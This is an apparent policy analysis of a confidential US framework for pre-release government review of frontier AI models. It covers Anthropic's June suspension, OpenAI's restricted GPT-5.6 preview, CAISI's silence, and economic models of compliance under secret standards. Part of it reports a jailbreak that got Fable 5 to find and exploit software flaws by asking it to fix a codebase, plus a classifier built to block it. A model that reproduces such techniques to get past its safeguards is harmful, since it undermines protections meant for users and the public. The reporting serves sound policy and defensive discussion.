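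| Cheaper models | Exempt; only top-tier products of US developers covered | Unnamed sources, via Politico and Semafor |
| Stage of submission | As close to launch-ready as possible | Unnamed sources |
| Reviewers | Officials from across the administration, not a single agency | Unnamed sources |
| Custody | High-security hosting, detailed access logs, limits on employee access | Unnamed sources |
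| Trusted partners | The government has cleared some; their names are withheld | Official index |
| Threshold and tests | Unknown | |
| Start, end and extension of the 30 days | Unknown, beyond the wording of the order | |
| Consequences of a worrying result | Unknown | |
| Sharing models with foreign governments | Unknown | |

Conner raises the last of these, which matters because Britain's AI Security Institute also tests American models. A developer would want to know whether taking part in the American review restricts what it may show the institute.

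The reported definition of a covered model excludes open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. The order sets a threshold by cyber capability and does not distinguish these from closed models, which developers keep on their own servers. An open-weight model that was very good at hacking could therefore meet the NSA's threshold and still fall outside the framework. Nolan notes that this would exclude the Chinese models that worry US officials most, those of Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI. American companies that work with open weights don't know whether they could submit a model. They might benefit from fewer obstacles, or lose customers to closed models that appear to have government approval.

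"National-security risk" is also broader than cyber capability. Perhaps a model must meet both the reported definition and the classified threshold. Or the threshold may define "state-of-the-art", in which case the phrase is vague only to people who cannot see the threshold. The published evidence doesn't show which reading is correct, and the companies at the briefing may not know either.

Companies were reportedly told to submit nearly finished models rather than early checkpoints, the copies that developers save partway through training. This is sensible for reviewers, because later training can change how well a model hacks and the public will use the final version, but it means that developers get an answer late. The order lets companies ask about models "under development", which suggests they might get an early indication, but that is unlikely if the government wants only nearly finished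 models. The company with the 400-billion-parameter model could notify the European Commission before training began, but would get the US government's answer months later.

The reported limits on employee access are harder to interpret, and a company would need to know what they cover before agreeing to a review. According to Axios, as quoted by Nolan, "employees would be limited from accessing models" during the review. Nolan thinks this may mean the developer's own staff. If so, the limits would be a considerable burden, because AI companies often use their unreleased models internally, and a company might lose some use of its best one for up to thirty days. The limits could also be a safety measure, since internal use is a known gap in proposals for regulating AI. But the order requires protection against insider risk while the government has access to the model, and the reported logs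 and secure hosting sound like ways to provide it. The limits may therefore apply to anyone who can reach the copy under review, including government employees, but not to the developer's other copies.

According to Bot Mutiny, the index lists 28 records, nearly all of them emails to AI labs, that identify trusted partners cleared for early access to a covered model. The government says it withheld them because it derived the partners from confidential customer lists. If so, developers probably name some of their existing customers and officials approve or reject them, which is a narrower process than an open call for hospitals and utilities. The records run from June 25 to September 17, so officials were clearing partners five weeks before the date on the framework. However, the government described these records in October and may have applied the term "covered model" to some of them in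 hindsight.

The index also makes the framework's status less clear. The office withheld the seven pages partly under Exemption 1 of the Freedom of Information Act, which protects classified national security information, and claimed that it could not separate out any part for release. This is hard to reconcile with the official's remark in August. Officials may have classified the document afterwards, it may have contained classified passages all along, or the official may have been speaking imprecisely. In any of these cases, companies outside the process cannot read the document.

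Several senators sent a letter asking for information about the framework, according to the Center for American Progress. In September, more than two dozen organizations from the left and the right asked the White House to publish it, arguing in a letter reported by Semafor that the government has a responsibility to share the parameters of its review. The White House had not published the framework by September 10, when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* appeared, or by mid-October, when Conner wrote.

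Later federal announcements have concerned other documents. On November 4, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and vice chair of a new federal task force on AI, promised to publish all the laws and regulations that apply to American AI labs "in the next week or two". He said he wanted to give the public confidence in the companies, and warned that Congress might otherwise write a law that could kill the industry, according to The Straits Times' *US Pentagon chief tech officer says government will detail laws*. A list of laws would not necessarily include a voluntary framework. The White House's December 3 statement set dates for the separate AI accord and did not mention the framework, according to CNA. No release or revision of the framework had come to light by then.

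Executive Order 14409 also seems to be unchanged. Executive Order 14434 of September 29 changed the term that agencies use for AI, but as Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) points out, it does not require them to alter earlier presidential actions. It also started a 60-day process to propose a legal definition of "super intelligence" to the president, but did not specify whether the proposal would be public.

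### The halt to CAISI's public reports

Developers might have learned something about the government's concerns from CAISI's published evaluations of what models could do and how they compared, but CAISI stopped publishing them. *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a June Wall Street Journal story available from Hindustan Times, gives the most detailed account of why. According to its unnamed sources, officials including Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, told the center to stop publishing its model assessments while agencies implemented the order. CAISI continued to test models internally. A White House spokeswoman praised Cairncross and said the administration was working closely together, but the reply the Journal quoted did not address the instruction.

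The story describes both a policy of secrecy and a dispute over control. Some officials resented Cairncross's growing influence and believed the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing. OpenAI lobbied to preserve CAISI. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises the White House on AI, and others warned that overzealous testing, no matter who ran it, could slow deployment. While completing the order, White House officials had told CAISI to remove its May announcement of agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI.

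There may also have been a security reason for withholding the reports. If the public knew which models were covered and could read CAISI's scores for them, it could estimate the classified threshold, much as a company could from its own results. The Journal's sources do not give this as the motive, but the same risk would apply to any government that publishes test results while keeping the threshold secret. It would be a weaker reason to withhold reports on chemistry or biology, which the order's benchmark does not measure.

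If the halt was meant to last only until the framework was finished, it should have ended in August. It was still in force in November, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News. NIST's website has an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, so officials may object mainly to reports on American models, but this is a guess.

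By then the center had lost some of its independence as well. Two former officials told the AP that the White House had recently asked the center's leaders to report informally to one of its offices. The center has had no permanent director since the last one resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST is filling in. Critics fear the White House could alter or mute the center's findings to suit the industry. Others think being closer to the president could bring the center more prominence and perhaps more money.

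A developer outside the briefings has therefore lost its best public clue to what federal testers find alarming. It can still build its own cyber tests, or compare its model with those the government is known to have delayed, but it can't check its results against the government's. Members of Congress began asking in August why the reports had stopped. In November the White House did not respond to the AP's specific questions about the center.

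## What agencies and companies did while the criteria were unpublished

Federal officials began restricting frontier models before they had finished the framework. On June 12, 2026, seven weeks before the framework's date, a Commerce Department directive led Anthropic to take two models offline. Two weeks later, OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the White House's request. Neither company could have looked up the standard that officials applied. Much of the public information about both cases comes from unnamed people with a stake in them.

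### The directive to Anthropic

On Tuesday, June 9, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Mythos 5 is unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, so Anthropic gave it only to a small group of partners, who use it for defense under Project Glasswing. Fable 5 was for the public and had much stronger safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company had worked with the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and several private organizations to attack those safeguards for thousands of hours before the launch. A source close to the company told Axios, in *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), that the government knew the release date and did not object. *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to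 foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters story carried by Dawn, cites a person close to Anthropic who said that the government had approved the release.

Two days after the launch, Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, told the administration that Amazon researchers had found a jailbreak, a way of getting past a model's safeguards. Accounts differ on how this came about. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the jailbreak on a call with White House officials about something else, and they sent him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Politico's *Inside the whirlwind 24 hours* (Cai and Haslett, 2026) cites a person familiar with Amazon's discussions who said the administration had asked Amazon for feedback. At least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning, according to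 Axios.

At 1 p.m. Eastern time on Friday, June 12, according to Axios' source at Anthropic, officials telephoned the company and gave it ninety minutes to take both models down because of an unspecified "national security threat". The directive itself, a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, arrived at 5:21. Users lost access at about 10 p.m., more than four and a half hours after the letter and about nine hours after the call. Summaries often confuse the phone call with the directive. Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026), which opened the group's disclosure lawsuit, incorrectly places the worldwide suspension within ninety minutes of the directive.

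Lutnick's letter required Anthropic to get a license before giving either model to anyone abroad or to any foreign national anywhere. *Howard Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, a Bloomberg story published by Business Standard, quotes the requirement and reports that he threatened criminal and civil penalties. American export rules treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export, so the letter also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut out everyone, including Americans.

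This was an export-control action, not a finding under the federal review. The executive order was ten days old, and agencies had until August 1 to set the classified threshold and write the framework. The order gives both jobs to departments other than Commerce, whose Bureau of Industry and Security handles export controls. Lutnick relied on a 2018 export-control law, though lawyers dispute whether it covers models that stay on a developer's own servers. The closest link to the review is that officials consulted the NSA about Amazon's findings, and the NSA's director has the central role in determining which models are covered. A White House official told Cai and Haslett that they then felt they had "proof".

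### What the government objected to

Officials have given several explanations for the directive, one of which concerns the jailbreak and Anthropic's response to it. David Sacks, the White House adviser, wrote on X that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called the jailbreak minor and refused to fix it, according to Semafor's *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*. Senior officials told Politico that they used export controls as a last resort after hours of asking Anthropic to work with them, according to Fortune (2026). A person familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that none of this would have happened if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause access.

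According to Reuters, Lutnick gave a different reason in his letter, writing that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models. Anthropic complained that the letter contained no specific details of the national security concern. Both accounts can be true, since Lutnick could name a general danger without giving evidence that these models had made it more likely.

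Officials were also worried about who already had Mythos. Herrera and Nolan relay a Washington Post report that officials approved Anthropic's list of 111 organizations due to get access, and that the company later told them it had added about 50 more. One of these was a South Korean telecommunications firm that officials suspected of ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said the company had quickly cut off a global telecommunications firm when the government asked. According to the Post, the NSA was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable's launch, so the jailbreak may have settled an argument already under way.

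Anthropic argues that officials overreacted to a trivial finding. Its June 12 statement described the technique as little more than asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix the flaws. It said the flaws were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them without any jailbreak. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), which reports the company's tests of its own product, adds that in one case Fable had written code showing how to exploit a flaw, and that every other model the company tried could do the same, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, read Amazon's report and told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with it, but Anthropic had shown her the report. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter supporting the company.

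Officials have not said which rule they applied, and a rival developer could infer at least three from the case, each requiring different preparation. The first is that a public model's safeguards must never fail. Anthropic objected that such a standard would "essentially halt all new model deployments", and many security experts agree that every current model can be jailbroken. The second is a limit on capability. An administration official told Axios that other models did not surpass the bar Mythos had set, and that anything at or above it would have to go through the administration. Better safeguards would not help a developer under that rule, because Fable and Mythos share a model. The third concerns foreign access, which a developer would address by vetting customers.

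### How Anthropic got its models back

Senior technical staff from Anthropic were in Washington by Sunday, June 14. By Tuesday the two sides had reached an impasse, according to Herrera and Nolan, but the talks resumed. On June 26 Lutnick wrote that Anthropic could, without a license, give Mythos 5 to the organizations listed in an annex to his letter. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reports that there are more than 100 of them, including major companies and government agencies. The letter did not mention Fable. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that Commerce had evaluated "diversion risks", the chance that the models would end up with the wrong users. Protect Democracy complains that the government has not published the list or the criteria for choosing the organizations on it.

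The Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models on June 30, after eighteen days, and Fable returned to the public on July 1. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests to the main one. Anthropic says the classifier blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99 percent of cases but also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. Anthropic also says that government researchers at CAISI tested both the new safeguards and those in place when Commerce imposed the controls, and found both extraordinarily strong.

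The release came with conditions. According to DW, Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, report malicious activity, and cooperate with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models. He reserved the right to reimpose the restrictions if circumstances changed or the company did not meet its commitments. Anthropic's own published list of commitments includes early government access to its most advanced models and their safeguards, staff to work alongside federal evaluators, and computing power for government research.

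Lutnick's wording makes this action harder to distinguish from the voluntary review. His June 26 letter refers to "trusted partners" and "Covered Models", both close to terms in the executive order. "Covered Models" is probably just the letter's label for Fable and Mythos, since the deadline for defining covered frontier models was still five weeks away. In a post on X, quoted in Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Lutnick said officials had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5". The order disclaims any authority for mandatory preclearance, but another developer could easily read the post as describing mandatory preclearance. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) criticizes the episode's volatility as bad for investors and no gain for security.

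In response to the missing standard, Anthropic is drafting a public scale for the severity of jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The draft scores a jailbreak on how far it takes the user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how little effort an attacker needs, and how easily others could find it. By Anthropic's account, Amazon's finding would score low on the first two. It might score higher on the others, since asking a model to fix some code takes little skill and would occur to almost anyone. The June outline did not explain how to combine the scores, so Anthropic and the government could still have disagreed about Fable even with this scale.

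### OpenAI's limited release of GPT-5.6

While Anthropic was still negotiating, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the White House's science office asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 only to a small set of government-approved partners at first. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) calls this the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. According to The Information, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff about the request on June 24 and said that complying was the best way to get the model to everyone quickly. The limited preview began on June 26, the day of Lutnick's letter about Mythos.

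Fortune (2026) reports that no public directive or threatened penalty lay behind the limits, and that OpenAI described its situation as voluntary, in contrast to Anthropic's. In its launch announcement, however, OpenAI wrote that this kind of government access process should not become "the long-term default", because it keeps the best tools from users, businesses and defenders. The company called the preview a short-term step while it worked with the administration on the framework and a repeatable process for later models.

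It is unclear who chose the partners. OpenAI says only that it shared their participation with the government, which suggests that the company drew up the list and officials looked at it. Quartz (2026), however, describes a "government-curated access list". Bot Mutiny, working from the government's index, described withheld emails clearing trusted partners. These begin on June 25, the day before the preview, so the earliest may concern GPT-5.6, but they could just as well concern Mythos.

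The administration had lifted the limits by July 8, less than two weeks after the preview began. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026) reports that CAISI did the testing and that OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions. OpenAI had said in June that companies and the government were operating before more concrete release standards were ready. CAISI must have found nothing alarming enough to prolong the limits, but the public has no standard to compare its findings with.

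### Drafting the framework and the August briefing

The companies most likely to undergo the review had been talking to the White House about it since the spring. Officials briefed executives from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on early plans in late April, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026). Some officials already favored a system that would give the government first access to new models without letting it block them, which is roughly what the June 2 order provides. In mid-June, while Anthropic's models were offline, Axios reported that other leading labs were working out how to comply with the order.

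The same three companies later made their joint edits to the draft framework. There was good reason to consult them, since reviewers who have never handled a frontier model could easily write access rules that no developer can follow. But neither the draft nor the edits are public, so outsiders cannot tell whether the companies corrected technical mistakes or softened the terms.

The wider briefing took place at the White House on Tuesday, August 4. Nolan lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia among the guests, though a source told her that only a handful of companies were in the room when officials discussed the framework. She reports that the companies agreed to the arrangement, but the White House has not disclosed who has accepted the framework or on what terms. According to Semafor, officials also told the companies that they would not publish the framework and planned to promote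 it at a public event later in August.

### The submission of GPT-6 Astra

In early September, Altman told Axios that OpenAI had submitted its new model, GPT-6 Astra, for review, and he called the process "productive". According to CBS News, which reported the remark, neither the government nor the companies have to publish the results of a review or say whether they took part.

Altman's comment is the best public evidence that a major developer has used the finished framework, but it contains little information about the review. "Productive" could mean that testers found a serious flaw and OpenAI fixed it, or only that the meetings were brief and cordial. Altman also had reason to be polite about officials who would probably review his next model. He told Axios that engaging closely with the US and British safety institutes would matter more as models became more capable.

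| | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| How the government became involved | Binding export-control directive | Request from two White House offices | OpenAI submitted the model |
| Timing | Three days after release | Before release | Altman disclosed it in early September |
| Immediate effect | Both models offline for all users | Preview for a small group of partners | Not public |
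| Known outcome | New classifier and commitments; controls lifted June 30 | CAISI testing; limits lifted by July 8 | Altman called the process "productive" |
| Published standard | None | None | None |

### Firms outside the room

Smaller and open-source developers were generally absent from the White House's previews of the framework, according to Semafor reporting cited in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026). In September, a coalition led by Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Center for Democracy and Technology asked for the framework to be published, arguing that secrecy entrenches the biggest labs while everyone else works without knowing the criteria.

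If the framework exempts cheaper models and covers only top-tier products, as unnamed sources say, most small companies have nothing to submit. A small company with a closed model near the frontier is in a harder position. Suppose a firm of sixty people builds one that hacks about as well as last year's best model. The firm can ask the government whether its model is covered, but it cannot read the framework to find out what it would be agreeing to.

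The resources needed to take part are another obstacle. OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington during the testing of GPT-5.6, and Anthropic has promised dedicated teams and computing power. The government may not expect the same of a company with sixty employees, but such a company has no public terms to check before it volunteers.

Companies that publish their models' weights do not know whether they may let the government test a model before release, as Nolan found. The framework explicitly disclaims any restriction on open models after release, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). Before release, however, an open-weight model sits on the developer's servers like any closed one, so the developer could in principle let the government test it for thirty days and then publish the weights. Such companies might have good reason to try this, since no developer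 can recall published weights if a tester finds a problem later.

Semafor reported another industry worry, that companies left out of the August briefing might not opt in because they know too little about the review. This is plausible, since a company's lawyers would hesitate to hand over its most valuable asset under terms they had not read. But it was a prediction made the week of the briefing, and without participation figures nobody outside government can tell whether it came true.

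### Willing participants or frightened ones

Anthropic complied with a legal order when it shut down its models, while OpenAI agreed to a request over GPT-5.6 and submitted Astra to a voluntary review. Their compliance doesn't show whether any of the models met a federal standard.

It is also unclear how many other developers have taken part. The 28 emails clearing trusted partners run to September 17, so the process was still active after Altman's remark, but the number of emails does not show how many models they concern. The government has not published how many models it has reviewed or the result of any review.

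Some of the cooperation was probably sincere. Anthropic had worked with the government on testing before release for nearly two years, and it voluntarily restricted the first Mythos model in April, before there was an order. On the day it shut Fable down, it repeated that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a transparent and fair statutory process. OpenAI had an agreement with CAISI well before GPT-5.6.

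Companies were also under pressure to take part. One person told Axios after the directive that "companies will not screw with the White House", and in August a source told it that the framework relies on companies wanting to be in the government's "good graces". The law firm HSF Kramer (2026) warns that the threat of sudden export controls makes it risky not to take part. Lutnick put a version of that threat in writing when he tied Anthropic's freedom from controls to its cooperation on future models. Some of the same people are also involved in both the voluntary review and the compulsory powers. Bessent, whose department is one of the three in charge of the review, and Sean Cairncross, whose office sent out the draft framework, were both on the calls with Amodei on June 12.

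A developer that declined a request and released its model on schedule without consequences would be good evidence that participation is voluntary in practice, but no such case is public. OpenAI received its request less than two weeks after the shutdown in which Anthropic lost its best product in one evening, so Altman had a reason to comply whatever he thought of the review itself.

Anthropic's experience also gives companies reason to doubt that taking part protects them. If its sources are right, officials helped test Fable, knew the launch date and raised no objection, yet the company lost the model three days later. HSF Kramer nevertheless suggests that cooperating may work better than going to court, since Anthropic negotiated an end to the controls in under three weeks.

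## How an unknown criterion changes spending on safeguards and release dates

A developer preparing for the federal review must decide how much to spend on safeguards and what launch date to promise before it knows the reviewers' criteria. The spending decision is an old problem in law and economics, because many laws demand "reasonable" care or forbid "substantial" harm without giving a figure. Choosing the launch date is mostly arithmetic. In both cases, much of the burden of secrecy depends on details that a government could change without publishing its criteria.

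### Spending against an unknown requirement

The standard analysis is in *Some Effects of Uncertainty on Compliance with Legal Standards* (Craswell and Calfee, 1984) and *Deterrence and Uncertain Legal Standards* (Craswell and Calfee, 1986). *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards* (Calfee and Craswell, 1985), a working paper for the Federal Trade Commission, sets out the mathematics. Craswell and Calfee find that uncertainty gives a company two opposing incentives, either of which can be stronger. The company has a reason to do less, because it may escape punishment for doing too little. It also has a reason to do more than the law requires, because each extra bit of care lowers its chance of being punished at all.

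In a simple version, the company chooses its safeguard spending, x, to make this sum as small as possible:

Expected cost = x + D × P(T > x)

T is the spending that the reviewers will turn out to require, P(T > x) is the chance that the company's spending, x, is too low, and D is the company's loss in that case. In *Harmful, Harmless, and Beneficial Uncertainty in Law*, Baker and Raskolnikov give essentially this formula for a company that faces a vague law and a fixed penalty. The amounts below are invented and are in millions of dollars.

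Let D be 100. If the company knows that T is 50, it spends 50, because spending less would cause the loss of 100 and spending more would gain it nothing.

Now suppose that the company can only guess at T. Its estimate follows a normal distribution centered on 50 with a standard deviation of 10, so there is roughly a two-thirds chance that T is between 40 and 60. If the company still spends 50, it has an even chance of falling short, and its expected cost is 50 plus half of 100, or 100. Spending another million at that point lowers the chance of falling short by about four percentage points, which reduces the expected loss by about four million. The company minimizes its expected total cost by spending about 66.6, the point at which another million lowers the chance by only one percentage point. It then has about a 5 percent chance of falling short and an expected total cost of about 71.4.

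With a standard deviation of 40, the company is so uncertain about T that spending another million never lowers the chance of falling short by a full percentage point, from any starting point, so every million spent saves less than a million. The company does best to spend nothing and accept an 89 percent chance of falling short, at an expected cost of about 89.4 million.

| Standard deviation of T | Best spending | Chance of falling short | Expected total cost |
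|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (T is known) | 50 | 0% | 50 |
| 10 | 66.6 | 5% | 71.4 |
| 20 | 73.5 | 12% | 85.5 |
| 30 | 72.7 | 23% | 95.2 |
| 40 | 0 | 89% | 89.4 |

A moderately uncertain company therefore spends more on safeguards than the reviewers require, but a very uncertain one may spend nothing. The switch happens abruptly. At a standard deviation of 30, spending 72.7 and spending nothing cost the company almost exactly the same, and with slightly more uncertainty it stops spending altogether. Officials who saw safeguards improve as their criteria became vaguer would have no warning that they were near this point.

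The company's costs are also lower in the last row than in the row above it. As the bell curve widens, the chance that the reviewers will require no extra safeguards grows, reaching about 11 percent in the last row, and a company that spends nothing benefits from that chance. Baker and Raskolnikov make the general point that, with a fixed penalty, more uncertainty can raise or lower a company's costs. In this example it lowers them, and the public gets a model without the extra safeguards.

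### What a company stands to lose

In a lawsuit, D would be damages or a fine. The federal review is voluntary and has no formal penalty, so here D stands for whatever the company loses when officials are unhappy with its model. That could be a delayed launch, restrictions on who may use the model, or lost favor with the government. On lost favor, Levi, Ridgway and colleagues warn in a client memo from the law firm Skadden, *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access*, that companies that stay out of the review may be at a disadvantage in winning government contracts, getting federal cybersecurity resources, and becoming trusted partners for other developers' models.

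For the largest developers, D may be far more than $100 million. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, according to the commentator thezvi in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, or about $183 million a day. If a new model brought in a tenth of that, a thirty-day delay would hold up about $550 million, though some of the money would still arrive later. For a company with sixty employees, $100 million is probably too high.

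These differences matter because the best amount to spend is very sensitive to D, the amount a company stands to lose. With a standard deviation of 40, a company should spend nothing if D is 100 but about 97 if D is 200. A company with a D of 60 would meet a known requirement of 50. But if the requirement is uncertain, with a standard deviation of just 10, the company should spend nothing, because even its best attempt to satisfy the reviewers has an expected cost of about 69. The same is true whenever D is between 50 and about 70. A single secret standard could therefore lead the biggest labs to overspend and smaller ones to give up.

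A developer may also doubt that officials consider safeguards at all. One reading of the June action against Anthropic is that officials judged its models by their capabilities, regardless of its safeguards. If that is the rule, spending on safeguards doesn't reduce the chance of action against the developer. In the example with D at 100 and a standard deviation of 10, the company should stop spending on safeguards once it thinks the probability of such a rule is above roughly 30%. Officials could remove this doubt by announcing that they take safeguards into account, without revealing how much they require.

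The calculation assumes that the company is risk-neutral (it cares only about average cost), that it can buy safeguards in any amount, and that the reviewers measure them correctly and review the model only once. It also assumes that the company gets no benefit from the safeguards outside the review. This last assumption is false, because customers want safeguards and a company may want them for its own reasons. "Nothing" in the table therefore means nothing beyond what the company would have spent anyway.

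The case for caution is mostly stronger if companies are not risk-neutral. Calfee and Craswell show that a risk-averse company has a stronger incentive to overcomply when it faces the full penalty for any violation. Baker and Raskolnikov list reasons why companies may avoid risk, such as managers who fear for their own positions and lenders who will not cover a bad year.

### A cliff or a slope

The most important assumption is that D is a fixed sum. In the example, a company that spends one dollar less than required loses as much as a company that ignored the requirement. Under the comparable rule in accident law, which Calfee and Craswell call "full damages", a careless defendant pays for all the harm, including the part that proper care would not have prevented. Under their alternative, "incremental damages", the defendant pays only for the harm that proper care would have prevented. A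 slight violation then costs almost nothing, so there is little reason to buy a margin of safety. They show that uncertainty under this rule can lead to too little care, but not to too much.

Legal scholars disagree about which rule courts follow. Schwartz (1998), in *Legal Error*, a survey of the field, explains the disagreement with the legal scholar Marcel Kahan's example of a fence that protects passers-by from cricket balls. The sensible height is ten feet, but a court wrongly demands eleven. If the owner pays only for balls that would have hit the extra foot, building it costs more than it saves, so the owner stops at ten. If the owner must pay for every ball that clears the fence, however high, the extra foot may be worth building because it removes all liability. Schwartz finds the first rule persuasive in principle, but suspects that courts use the second when they can't easily tell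 which harm was avoidable. He concludes that under the second rule, uncertainty generally leads to too much care unless it is very great, which matches the table.

The effect on a frontier developer depends on whether officials ask for one more filter or stop the launch. In the June suspension, Anthropic lost both models completely over what it considered a minor flaw. A more gradual review might let a developer add the missing safeguards late, at twice what they would have cost earlier. The best choice in the example is then to spend 50 in advance, whether the standard deviation is 10 or 40, so spending no longer drops suddenly to zero. The expected total cost is about 58 in the first case and 82 in the second. However, if late safeguards cost no more than early ones, the developer's best choice is to spend nothing in advance and wait to hear what the reviewers want.

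A promise to respond in proportion to the shortfall would therefore make spending much steadier without revealing the threshold. Calfee and Craswell also consider relaxing the standard itself to correct excess caution. That works less well when the criterion is confidential, because a developer that doesn't know about the change will keep spending as before.

### When uncertainty helps a company

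Unlike Calfee and Craswell, Baker and Raskolnikov ask whether uncertainty leaves the regulated company better or worse off. Their answer depends on how the regulator treats the margin by which a company misses or exceeds the standard. Under what they call targeted enforcement, the regulator is more likely to act against a company that misses the standard by a lot. Under cautious preapproval, a company needs permission to act, and the regulator is more likely to grant it to a company that exceeds the standard by a lot.

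A numerical example illustrates both results. Suppose a company chooses a safeguard level of 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the standard is known to be 0.5. Under the first system, the chance of enforcement equals the amount by which the company falls short of the standard, so it is zero. Under the second, the chance of approval equals the amount by which the company exceeds the standard, so it is 10 percent. Now suppose the standard is equally likely to be 0.2 or 0.8, which leaves the average at 0.5. The chance of enforcement rises to 10 percent, because half the time the company falls short by 0.2. But the chance of approval also rises, to 20 percent, because half the time the company exceeds the standard by 0.4.

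Uncertainty thus hurts a company that regulators may punish and helps one that needs their permission. The federal review is voluntary, so formally developers face neither punishment nor a need for permission. But a developer that thinks it needs approval in practice might gain from a vague standard if officials are cautious and might have set a clear standard high. This could give some companies a reason not to press hard for publication, although nothing public shows that any developer has reasoned this way.

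Most companies seem to prefer certainty. Baker and Raskolnikov cite a survey by the accounting firm Grant Thornton of 2,580 businesses in 35 jurisdictions, conducted while governments were rewriting international tax rules. Three quarters said they would accept higher taxes in exchange for clearer guidance on acceptable tax planning, though their answers didn't commit them to paying more, and tax is very different from frontier AI.

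### Taking part as a yes-or-no choice

Some scholars whom Schwartz surveys treat compliance as all or nothing. On that assumption, mistakes by the authorities always reduce compliance. Suppose that meeting a standard costs a company 50 and failing the review costs it 100. If reviewers never make mistakes, complying costs 50 and not complying costs 100. If they wrongly fail 20 percent of good models and wrongly pass 40 percent of bad ones, complying costs 70 on average (50 plus 20 percent of 100) and not complying costs 60 (60 percent of 100). The company is then better off ignoring the standard, even though the reviewers are right more often than not.

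This version suits all-or-nothing decisions, such as whether to install a customer vetting system or volunteer for the review. The earlier formula better fits decisions about how much to spend on testing. The two versions can lead to opposite predictions about the same secret standard, so there is little support for a general claim that secrecy makes companies more careful or less careful.

There is little evidence to settle the question. Schwartz complained in 1998 that scholars did not know how often legal errors occur or how they affect behavior. Raskolnikov's *Probabilistic Compliance* (2017) found in simulations that less uncertainty tends to make companies take more compliant positions, whereas in the example above they cut back as the standard becomes clearer. There seem to be no public figures on what any developer spent because of the federal review. Anthropic's new classifier is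 the nearest case, but Anthropic built it to end the suspension, after officials had objected to a specific weakness, so it is poor evidence of how a developer prepares for an unknown standard.

### Release dates

A company can plan its spending around averages. Baker and Raskolnikov find that a risk-neutral company doesn't mind a wider spread of possible penalties if the average stays the same, so an equal chance of losing 50 or 150 is as bad as a certain loss of 100. Averages are less useful for planning a launch date. If a developer has promised customers a date and booked computing capacity for it, a month-long review can delay the launch even if reviews are short on average.

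Suppose that 40 percent of a developer's models are covered and that every review takes 30 days. Both figures are assumptions, and nobody outside the process knows the true share. If the developer can check a published threshold in advance, it adds 30 days to the schedule of each covered model and nothing to the others. The average buffer is 40 percent of 30 days, or 12 days.

If the developer doesn't know which models are covered and wants a 95 percent chance of meeting each release date, it has to add 30 days to every schedule. With a shorter buffer, it would miss the date whenever the model was covered, which is 40 percent of the time. Over ten models, the developer would set aside 300 days, instead of the 120 it would need if it knew which were covered. The extra 180 days would go to the six models that needed no review.

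The developer can avoid most of this waste without seeing the threshold, as long as it knows whether its own model is covered before it sets its release date. If the government answers early, the average buffer is again 12 days. If the developer has to stop work and wait five days for the answer, every model loses five days and the average is 17, which still avoids 13 of the 18 unnecessary days.

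| What the developer knows when it sets the date | Buffer if covered | Buffer if not covered | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| The published threshold | 30 days | 0 days | 12 days |
| An early answer, with no waiting | 30 days | 0 days | 12 days |
| An answer after a five-day wait | 35 days | 5 days | 17 days |
| Nothing | 30 days | 30 days | 30 days |

Developers should be able to ask for such an answer, as the law firm Ropes & Gray notes in a client alert. But officials have no deadline and reportedly prefer nearly finished models, so the answer may come after the developer has promised a release date.

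An early answer must also be reliable. A model can get better at hacking in the last weeks of training, so officials who test an early version might give only a provisional opinion. If that opinion is wrong for 10 percent of covered models and 10 percent of uncovered ones, about 7 percent of the models that officials describe as not covered will turn out to be covered. The developer then still needs a buffer on every model to keep its 95 percent promise. If the error rates are 5 percent, the share falls to about 3 percent and the developer can drop the buffer. Officials would solve the problem more simply by committing to stand by an early answer unless the model changes substantially.

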